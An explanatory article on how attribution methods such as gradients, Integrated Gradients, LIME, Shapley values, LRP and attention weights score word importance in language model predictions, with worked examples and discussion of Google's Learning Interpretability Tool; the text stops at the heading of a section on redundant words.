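# Can word and phrase importance scores explain a single prediction of a language model?

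## What does an importance score say about a prediction?

An importance score is a number that expresses how much one word or phrase in a text mattered to one prediction of a language model. Attribution methods compute these scores, and some programs display them by colouring the text, with stronger colours for larger scores. Developers and researchers use these displays when they want to know why a model gave a particular answer, often a wrong one.

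A sentiment classifier is a model that sorts texts, such as the short film review "this movie was terrible!", into negative and positive. A program called a tokenizer first splits the review into tokens, the units of text that the model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Here the tokens would probably be the four words and the exclamation mark, but a rarer word might be split into two or three pieces. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and uses all the embeddings together to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. If the logits are 2.0 for negative and −1.5 for positive, a standard formula converts them into probabilities that add up to one, about 0.97 and 0.03. The model predicts the class with the higher probability, which here is negative.

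Datasets for testing such models usually include a gold label for each text, which is the answer recorded as correct. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, people labeled each sentence 0 for negative or 1 for positive, according to *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, a tutorial from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team. Annotators make mistakes, and some sentences have no clear sentiment, so the model is not always wrong when its prediction differs from the gold label.

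A salience map shows the review with each token coloured by its importance score. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text* describes the two colour scales that Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) uses. LIT uses shades of purple for attribution methods that give only the size of an effect. For methods that also give a direction, it colours positive scores green and negative scores red. If the scores are for the class "negative", the word "terrible" should be green because it supports that class, but a newcomer can easily misread the green as approval of the film.

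### The tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, under its original name, as an open-source platform for investigating why a model made a given prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens when someone changes the input in a controlled way. Programs for each of these tasks already existed, but moving between them could take days. LIT put tools for all three side by side in a browser window, as separate panels called "modules". The 2020 version had ten, and four matter most for studying single predictions: the data table, the confusion matrix, the salience maps and the datapoint editor.

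A user who wants to study errors might begin with the confusion matrix, a grid that sorts examples by gold label and prediction. The cells off the diagonal hold the examples where the two disagree, and clicking a cell selects its examples. According to PAIR's *ui guide*, the selection carries over to the other modules, so the user can then pick one example from the data table. The salience maps module colours that example's tokens and shows the results of several attribution methods side by side. In the datapoint editor, the user can make a what-if edit (a deliberate change to one input), such as deleting "terrible", and compare the model's new prediction with the old one.

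The tool's name changed in December 2022. Wang (2022), in the notice *Learning Interpretability Tool* that accompanied version 0.5, explained that "Learning" reflected new features for images and tables. The tool's own site, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, still lists version 1.2 as its latest news, but the Python package index has version 1.3.1. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates that version to 20 December 2024, and it was still the newest one there in July 2026. The code repository, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes LIT as a research project "under active development by a small team" and not an official Google product. "Active" seems overstated after some nineteen months without a release. The tool is still available, though, and how often the team updates it doesn't affect what its scores mean.

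### The explained output

Every set of importance scores concerns one quantity, called the explained output. For a classifier, this is typically the logit or the probability of one class. PAIR stresses that salience is always relative to one class, so a score for the word "terrible" means little unless the reader knows which class it refers to.

A word's score also depends on whether the explained output is a logit or a probability. In the example above, the two logits are 3.5 apart. A word that widens this gap by 1 raises the probability of "negative" from 0.97 to 0.99. In a review on which the model was undecided, the same widening would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. When the explained output is the probability, low scores for every word in a very confident prediction may therefore only mean that the probability had little room to move.

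A model that writes text has no short list of classes, so the user has to choose which part of its output to examine. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a LIT module for such models. The user chooses one or more tokens of a response, and the module returns scores for the tokens that precede them. These scores relate to the model's tendency to produce the chosen tokens, so choosing other tokens will generally give different scores for the same prompt. According to PAIR's *Components and Features*, the module can display the scores by token, word, sentence, line or paragraph. The larger units are useful for a long prompt, where scores for hundreds of word fragments would be hard to read.

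### Three meanings of "important"

Even after we choose which output to explain, "this word was important" can mean several things. It can mean that the output is sensitive to the word, so that a slight change to the numbers in the token's embedding would change the output. Gradient methods measure this sensitivity by computing the slope of the output with respect to those numbers. The changed embedding may not correspond to any actual word, so sensitivity describes how the model behaves at embeddings very close to this input and does not directly describe how it behaves on any other sentence someone could write.

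An untrained reader of a salience map probably takes a word's score to mean that removing the word would change the output. This reading is more concrete, but it leaves open what should take the word's place. One can delete the word, replace it with a mask token, or set its embedding to zero, and the model may respond differently to each. Deleting a word can also break the sentence, and then the output reflects the broken sentence as well as the missing word.

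An importance score can also be read as a word's share of the output. The method compares the text with a baseline input, which stands for absent text, and divides the difference in output among the tokens. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a worked example from the Python library shapiq, does this for a six-token review, with a fully masked version as the baseline. The six scores range from −0.019 to 0.156 and add up to about 0.47. On this reading, that total is the full difference in output between the masked text and the review.

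A made-up classifier shows how much the three readings can differ. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 when a review contains no negative words and 0.98 when it contains one or more. Tiny changes to a word's embedding don't affect the probability. The three readings then give the following numbers for the word "terrible".

| Review | Sensitivity | Drop after removal | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
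| "this movie was terrible!" | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "this movie was terrible and boring!" | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

In the first review, "terrible" is the only reason for the prediction, yet its sensitivity is zero. In the second, removing "terrible" also gives a score of zero, because "boring" alone keeps the probability at 0.98. The share of "terrible" is 0.24 because the two words have identical roles and split the 0.48 equally. These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things, so the zero in the second review doesn't mean that the model ignored "terrible".

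Conversely, a prediction can be highly sensitive to a word whose removal would not change the prediction. Suppose a classifier is undecided about "this movie was okay" and would be equally undecided without "okay". A slight shift of that word's embedding towards "great" or "awful" may still push the prediction to positive or negative.

LIT's guidance blurs this distinction somewhat. PAIR suggests reading a positive score to mean that we would expect the model to be less confident in the class without the token. It offers this reading for gradient-based scores too, although computing a gradient does not involve removing anything. PAIR also warns in the same tutorial that gradients can saturate. A token that influences the prediction may get a gradient of zero, as "terrible" does in the table, and PAIR concedes that there is no simple way to tell such a token from an irrelevant one. PAIR's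 reading is best taken as a prediction about what a what-if edit would show. PAIR recommends using the scores as a starting point for hypotheses, which the user then tests on edited examples.

### Faithful and plausible

An importance score can look right to a person without being right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is a broad term, so for importance scores we can use a narrower definition and call them faithful if they reflect what the output depended on. The three readings above give "depended" different meanings, so a score can be faithful under one reading and unfaithful under another. For example, a score of zero for "terrible"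 in the longer review accurately describes the effect of removing the word, but not the word's share.

Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful by imagining a system whose heat maps have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. If the model correctly labels "this movie was terrible!" as "negative", the system might well highlight "terrible". Most people would find this convincing. But the highlight is unfaithful because the system chose the word at random, and it would be unfaithful even if the model had relied on "terrible".

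The imaginary system would also help people guess when to trust the model, because they would see sensible-looking highlights on correct answers and silly ones on wrong answers. It would do well in an experiment that measured only how well people guessed, although its maps contain no information about which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can establish faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. The danger is greatest where someone acts on the supposed reasons. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation.

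A map can therefore look odd without being bad. If a classifier has learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of anger, a faithful map of our review might highlight the exclamation mark. This matters especially for wrong predictions, where the model may well have relied on something no sensible reader would. We should be at least as suspicious of a map that makes such an error look reasonable as of one that makes it look strange.

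Giving each word a single number is also a problem when words affect the prediction jointly. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and they point out that using one assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. It fails for the review with "terrible and boring", where removing either word alone changes nothing but removing both lowers the probability by 0.48. Scoring each word zero leaves out this joint effect, while scoring each 0.24 gives the correct total but the wrong effect for removing one word.

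For reasons like this, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task but not another, for one group of similar inputs, or even for a single input. The last possibility matters to someone looking at one salience map, because that map's scores could be trustworthy even if the method fails elsewhere, provided someone can show that the method is faithful on that input. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to the research community to work out how to test this.

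### The role of the gold label

An attribution method computes an ordinary importance score from the model and the input, without using the gold label. The score describes what moved the model towards or away from an output, whether or not that output was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels either, because we should be able to interpret wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. A test that rewards scores for pointing to the reasons behind the correct answer compares them with what the model should have done.

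In LIT, a label field in the input specifies which class to explain. PAIR shows this with the review used here, where a 0 selects the gradients of the negative class and a 1 selects those of the positive class. Developers typically choose to explain the predicted class, but the same field can also hold a dataset's gold labels. If the model takes its target from there, the scores explain the gold class. This makes no difference when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the user may be looking at scores for a class the model didn't predict. The gold label still gives no evidence about the model's reasons, because it only determines which class the scores explain.

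Wexler and Tenney (2020) announced LIT in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, which included a salience map of a wrong prediction. In the caption, they wrote that the word "laughable" seemed to be "incorrectly raising the positive sentiment score". The claim that the word raises this score is about the model, and a what-if edit could support or undermine it. "Incorrectly" adds a judgement about the review, made by a person who knows what "laughable" usually means. If an annotator had labelled the review positive, the importance score for "laughable" would have been the same for the same explained output.

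## How are the scores computed?

In a model as simple as a weighted sum, there is little doubt about how much each word contributes. The output is f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is a number that represents word i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Word i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and setting xᵢ to zero lowers the output by that amount whatever the other words are. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models.

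In a language model, unlike in a weighted sum, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. PAIR's tutorial on salience maps offers four methods for text: Grad L2 Norm, Grad · Input, Integrated Gradients and LIME. The last three would all return wᵢxᵢ on the linear model above, with zero standing for an absent word, but they can return quite different numbers on a language model.

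### Grad L2 Norm and Grad · Input

Both methods use the gradient. The model first runs on the text. A second calculation, called a backward pass, then works back from the explained output f to find its slope with respect to every number in the embeddings. If token i has the embedding eᵢ = (eᵢ₁, …, eᵢd), its gradient is the list of slopes gᵢ = (gᵢ₁, …, gᵢd). A single backward pass gives the gradients of all the tokens, so both methods are fast. The user only chooses the class to explain and does not have to set a baseline input or number of samples.

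Grad L2 Norm is the length of a token's gradient:

scoreᵢ = √(gᵢ₁² + … + gᵢd²)

The length of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast f would change if the embedding moved slightly in the direction that affects f most. This is importance in the sense of "sensitivity". Because a length is never negative, the score does not show whether the token supports the class or opposes it.

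Grad · Input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

scoreᵢ = eᵢ₁gᵢ₁ + … + eᵢdgᵢd

This score can be positive or negative. DEEL's *Gradient ⊙ Input*, a page of software documentation, traces the method to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Lecture slides by Lee (2022) explain that if the model behaved like a straight line with the slope it has at the actual text, the score would equal the drop in f after setting the token's embedding to zero. Grad · Input therefore estimates the effect of removing a token without removing it, and the estimate is only as good as the straight-line assumption.

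Grad L2 Norm and Grad · Input can disagree even though they use the same gradient. Take a token with the two-number embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient (2, 1). Its Grad L2 Norm score is √5, or about 2.24, but its Grad · Input score is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. The output is sensitive to changes in this embedding, but moving the embedding slightly towards zero barely changes the output.

Gradients also tend to be noisy in deep models, because the slope can change abruptly between very similar inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a reason for the low faithfulness of Grad · Input on large transformers, the type of network used in most current language models.

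### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Gradients fail more predictably when the output has levelled off, a problem called gradient saturation. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so Grad L2 Norm is 0 and Grad · Input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet f(2) is 1 and f(0) is 0, and x is the only input that could account for the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written in a different form, to argue that plain gradients are unsuitable for attribution. They require a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

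Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the flattening near a probability of 1, but it doesn't help with flat regions inside the model.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline input to the actual input. For one number xᵢ in the input, with the baseline value x′ᵢ, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

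Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them. A token's score is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its embedding and can be positive or negative.

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the line runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In a code notebook, Potts ran a similar check on a small model whose output rises from 0 to 1 between two inputs. Grad · Input gave 0 for both inputs, while Integrated Gradients gave 0 and 1.

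The scores always add up in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

IG₁ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

For this reason, Integrated Gradients fits the "share of the output" reading. But if the baseline already gets a probability of 0.50 for "negative", the scores account only for the difference from 0.50.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, each of which needs its own gradient. Too few steps give an inaccurate score. With the paper's formula, 5 steps in the example give a score of 0.8, 25 give 0.96 and 99 give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the true value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output and increasing m if they don't.

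LIT allows between 5 and 100 steps. Its lowest settings are below the paper's recommendation, and even 100 steps may be too few for some models. The user can also choose the class and whether to normalise the scores. Normalising rescales the scores, so the sum check has to be done on the unnormalised ones.

Choosing the baseline is harder than choosing the number of steps. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the score would be f(2) − f(1) = 0. Both scores are correct, because x made a difference compared with 0 but none compared with 1. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, which PAIR also describes as the typical baseline. No actual text has such embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural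 way to represent a word with no importance. This tendency is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model treats zeros as blank text.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists alternative baselines such as padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and unrelated text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The problem extends beyond Integrated Gradients. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021), which describes a software library of attribution methods, lists LIME, occlusion and the variants of SHAP among those that depend on a baseline. Even Grad · Input has an implicit baseline of zero.

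Most points on the line from the baseline to the text don't correspond to real words either, so the average includes slopes at inputs that never occurred in training. The Bau Lab notes describe a 2024 variant that follows a curved path closer to the embeddings of real words.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because they say it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. They also argue that only path-based methods have a certain set of desirable properties, including completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It proves that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies each of four new sets of conditions. Anyone who accepts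 the conditions has a reason to prefer the method, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. To explain the prediction for a single text, it runs the model on many altered versions of that text and then fits a simple formula that predicts the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for use with any classifier.

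1. Split the text into n words. A list z′ of ones and zeros then describes any altered version, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each missing word.
2. Create N altered versions. For each one, draw at random how many words to keep and which ones.
3. Run the model on every version z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each version a weight that falls as it becomes less similar to the original text x. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between the two texts and σ is the kernel width.
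5. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ by choosing the values of w that make the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible.

The fitted weight wᵢ is the importance score of word i. It is positive if the word's presence tends to raise the output in the altered texts, and negative if the word's presence tends to lower it. The original version also limits how many words get a score, so that a person can understand the result.

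LIME takes longer with more samples, because each sample requires another run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes per prediction for a large image network. PAIR warns that LIME can be slow and that its scores can be noisy for longer texts, which have more words to remove.

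In LIT the user can set the output field and class, the number of samples, the kernel width, the mask token and the random seed. The mask token replaces each removed word. The seed fixes the random draws, so running LIME again with the same seed gives the same result. Running it with several seeds is an easy way to check whether a score depends on the draw. If a word's score changes sign between seeds, the user needs more samples before interpreting it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that training LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

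Kernel width is less intuitive, and more samples can't make up for a poor choice. The made-up classifier from earlier gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 if the text has at least one negative word and 0.50 if it has none. Suppose the linear model is fitted to four versions of the six-word review "this movie was terrible and boring": the full review, the two versions that lack only one negative word, and the version that lacks both. The table shows the resulting score of "terrible" with the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text.

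| Kernel width σ | Weight of the version without either word | Score of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With a wide kernel, the score for "terrible" equals the word's share of the output. With a narrow kernel, the version without either word gets almost no weight, and the score approaches the effect of removing "terrible" alone, which is zero. The score changes even though the classifier, the review and the word stay the same, so a LIME score has no clear meaning for a reader who doesn't know the kernel width.

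The linear model may also fit the classifier badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They point out that one can measure how well the linear model matches the classifier on the altered texts and show this to the user. If the match is poor, there is good reason to disregard the scores, even if they look sensible.

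### Words and word pieces

Gradient methods score the model's input tokens, which may be pieces of words. LIT's version of LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks and scores whole words. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into two pieces, the gradient methods return two scores for it and LIME returns one. PAIR warns that the two kinds of results often can't be compared.

For some methods, you can score a whole word by adding up the scores of its pieces. The sum of two Integrated Gradients scores is the two pieces' combined share, and the sum of two Grad · Input scores estimates the effect of setting both pieces to zero. Adding doesn't work for Grad L2 Norm. If two pieces have gradients of length 3 and 4, their scores add up to 7, but the gradient for the whole word has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

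Even after such a correction, different methods' scores measure different things. A LIME score may measure the effect of replacing a word with a mask token, while an Integrated Gradients score measures the effect of moving the word's embedding to zero. The scales also differ in LIT, where Grad L2 Norm scores run from 0 to 1 and scores from the signed methods run from −1 to 1. A score of 0.4 from one method therefore can't be read as twice a score of 0.2 from another.

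### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct way to find out what a word does is to remove it and run the model again. This is leave-one-out occlusion, and its formula is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as its reference for a word's true importance but calls it computationally prohibitive, because it needs one extra run for each token. This is a fair objection for a long prompt and a large model, but a review of 20 tokens needs only 21 runs, far fewer than LIME often uses. The paper removes a token by hiding it from the model's attention, and concedes that this may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

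Leave-one-out gives "terrible" a score of zero when "boring" is also present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing a word in every possible company:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. If the words are added to an empty text one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when word i is added. In "terrible and boring", whichever negative word is added first raises the probability by 0.48 and the other doesn't change it, so each gets 0.24.

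Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their SHAP method on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that, among methods that approximate the output as a constant plus one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the constant and the scores add up exactly to the output. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

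The proof applies only once someone has chosen what the model receives when a word is absent. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the model's average output over all inputs that share the remaining words. This average is hard to compute, so in practice they approximate it. Others replace the absent word with a mask token, as in shapiq's worked example. Each choice has its own unique Shapley values, so the theorem doesn't determine which scores are right for a given review.

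Reasonable methods can give very different scores for the same function. The table shows the scores for f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both inputs.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad · Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all the way from the baseline to the input. Leave-one-out gives full credit to both inputs, since setting either to zero brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and admit that preferring their own result to the Shapley one seems "somewhat subjective".

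The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the words. That is 1,024 subsets for ten words and more than a million for twenty. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values with the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME but replaces LIME's kernel. A version that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For six words, a version with one word gets the same weight as a version with five, about 0.17, while a version with three words gets about 0.03. The full text and the empty text get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up. LIME's kernel, by contrast, favours versions close to the full text. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME's usual settings do not recover Shapley values and so lack at least one of the properties in their theorem. Anyone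 who wants to know how the model behaves near the actual text may not mind.

The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorials page, *Model probing for understandable, reliable, and fair NLP*, lists Kernel SHAP under tabular data. PAIR's tutorial doesn't include Kernel SHAP among the methods for text.

Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, allow a faster way to test subsets, because nothing they compute for a token depends on later tokens. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) uses this to get a prediction after every token in a single run. It treats the prediction after token i as an approximation of what the model would predict from the first i tokens alone. A token's score is the change in prediction when it appears. The method adds tokens in only one order, so with our made-up classifier "terrible" would get all 0.48 and "boring" would get zero because it comes later.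 Kariyappa and colleagues note that using a single order makes these scores worse than Shapley values, and they offer a second version that repeats the process with randomly masked texts.

The Bau Lab notes advise caution when using LIME and SHAP on transformers. They cite 2024 research that found transformers cannot represent additive models, in which every word contributes independently. This finding does not seem to be reason enough to avoid the methods, because LIME only needs the model to be roughly additive on the altered texts it samples, and the Shapley formula applies to any function. Users can check whether LIME's condition holds.

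### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A model consists of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the explained output and works backwards, dividing it among the numbers in each layer until it reaches the tokens. The amount each number receives is its relevance. In a linear layer, a number zⱼ is the sum of contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ from the layer below, and the basic rule passes back relevance in proportion to them:

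Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a number receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 4, the rule passes back 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. This is the conservation principle. The resulting token scores can be positive or negative and are meant to add up to the output, like those of Integrated Gradients.

Transformers contain operations that this rule doesn't cover. In their attention layers, the model computes a weight for each token it can read and uses these weights to mix information from the tokens. In symbols,

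A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV

Q, K and V are three sets of numbers computed from the tokens, d is the length of each token's list in Q and K, and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights, A, that add up to one. The output O is the product of A and V, which both depend on the text. CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP, treats A as fixed and passes all relevance to V. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also skipped the multilayer perceptron blocks, the other main component of a transformer.

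AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, divides relevance equally between A and V. It then passes A's half through the softmax with the rule

Rᵢ = aᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where aᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ is the attention weight it becomes, and R′ is the relevance that arrived at the weights. Some relevance goes missing at this point. A softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that no token should get credit for this default. They assign that part to a constant and don't pass it on, so the token scores may not add up exactly to the output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the same rules and also leaves out the constant.

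AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass, which makes it attractive for large models. It requires no samples or steps, but it does require access to the model's internals and a suitable rule for every type of operation in the model.

You and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such rules, which is that the scores can depend on the order of the arithmetic even when the function and its output stay the same. Consider the product x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a program computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, equal splitting gives the scores 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with x₂x₃, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number in either order, and the order doesn't affect Integrated Gradients either. AttnLRP scores therefore partly reflect how someone built the model, while a reader of a salience map usually wants to know how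 the model's output depends on the text.

You et al. also compared LRP with leave-one-out on BERT, an older transformer, which they had trained to classify film reviews. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP scores therefore can't be relied on to predict what removing a word would do. They may still be correct as shares of the output, which leave-one-out doesn't measure.

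### Attention weights

Researchers have used the attention weights in A as explanations, although several features of the model make this use doubtful. They chose these weights because they look like importance scores, since they are positive and add up to one, and because displaying them requires no extra computation.

A token with a large attention weight may still contribute little. The weight multiplies the token's numbers in V, and if those are close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention weights are not specific to a class, so the same weights would have to explain both "negative" and "positive". A token can also affect the output through routes other than attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 about an earlier type of model. In a transformer with many layers, each position comes to hold a mixture of information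 from many tokens, so a weight in a late layer applies to that mixture and not to the original word.

The Bau Lab notes summarise the best-known tests, by Jain and Wallace in 2019. They found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores, and that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to call either set the explanation. You et al. cite a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter from the same year as clarifying when attention weights can be informative. The weights do accurately describe one step of the computation, and the Bau Lab notes recommend them for tasks such as checking whether a model attends to padding. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input tokens. This addresses the mixing of information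 between tokens, but still leaves out V and the other parts of the model.

### LIT's guide to choosing a method

PAIR's tutorial includes a flow chart for choosing among the four methods. If the model doesn't provide gradients, LIME is the only choice. If it does, Grad L2 Norm and Grad · Input are fast but can saturate. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation but takes much longer, needs the embeddings as well as the gradients, and requires some tuning. PAIR advises against relying heavily on Grad · Input unless the model is an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. In one of the tutorial's examples, which uses a small sentiment classifier that isn't an LSTM, Grad · Input gave scores opposite to those of the other methods.

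The chart sorts methods mainly by what the model provides and how long they take, and doesn't consider what the user wants to know. To find out the effect of deleting a word, a user would do better to delete it in the datapoint editor than to use any of the four methods. A user who wants to divide the output among the words has a reason to choose Integrated Gradients, if the zero baseline makes sense for the model.

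PAIR writes that "salience methods are imperfect". It cites research showing that they often respond to factors that play no part in the prediction, that people overtrust or misuse them, and that their usefulness can depend on the model's architecture. It recommends looking for patterns that several methods share. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they work differently. For example, Grad L2 Norm and Grad · Input use the same gradient, so if a word's gradient has saturated, both will score it zero, and their agreement is no evidence that the word is irrelevant.

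## Can one phrase be scored apart from its sentence?

Words often change each other's effect, and a single number per word or phrase doesn't fully capture that interaction. An invented classifier with only two relevant words, "not" and "ultimate", illustrates this. The words come from a real film review discussed in the next section, but the numbers are made up. The output being explained is the logit for "negative".

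| Relevant words in the review | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "ultimate" | −3 |
| "not" | 1 |
| both | 2 |

On its own, "ultimate" is praise and lowers the score, while "not" alone raises it slightly. A review with both, such as "not the ultimate thriller", scores higher than one with only "not".

Leave-one-out starts from the review with both words. Deleting "not" lowers the score from 2 to −3, so "not" gets 5. Deleting "ultimate" lowers it from 2 to 1, so "ultimate" gets 1. Shapley values average each word's effect over the two orders in which the words could be added. "Not" raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes after "ultimate", so its Shapley value is 3. "Ultimate" lowers the score by 3 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is −1.

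One salience map would therefore colour "ultimate" green and the other red, although neither method has made an error. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting the word from this review, which contains "not". The Shapley value averages this effect with the word's effect in a text without "not". Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) give a similar example, "not interesting", in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Deleting "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so leave-one-out gives a word of praise a negative sentiment score.

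Both pairs of scores leave out the interaction, which is the part of the output that depends on the two words being together:

I = f(both) − f("not" only) − f("ultimate" only) + f(neither) = 2 − 1 − (−3) + 0 = 4

If the words acted independently, their separate effects of 1 and −3 would add up to −2. The actual score is 2, so the combination adds 4. Leave-one-out counts this 4 twice, once for each word, while Shapley values give each word half. Each word's Shapley value is therefore 2 lower than its leave-one-out score.

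A reader who sees only the Shapley values can't work out the interaction, or tell whether deleting a word would raise or lower the score. Another classifier might always add 3 for "not" and subtract 1 for "ultimate". It would give this review the same score of 2 and the words the same Shapley values. But deleting "ultimate" would raise its score to 3, whereas the same deletion lowers our classifier's score to 1.

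The size of an interaction also depends on which output is explained. Suppose two words each widen the gap between the "negative" and "positive" logits by 2, whatever else the review contains. Their interaction on this gap is zero. If the model is undecided without them, the probability of "negative" is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The interaction on the probability scale is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, because the second word has less room to raise the probability.

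### Redundant words

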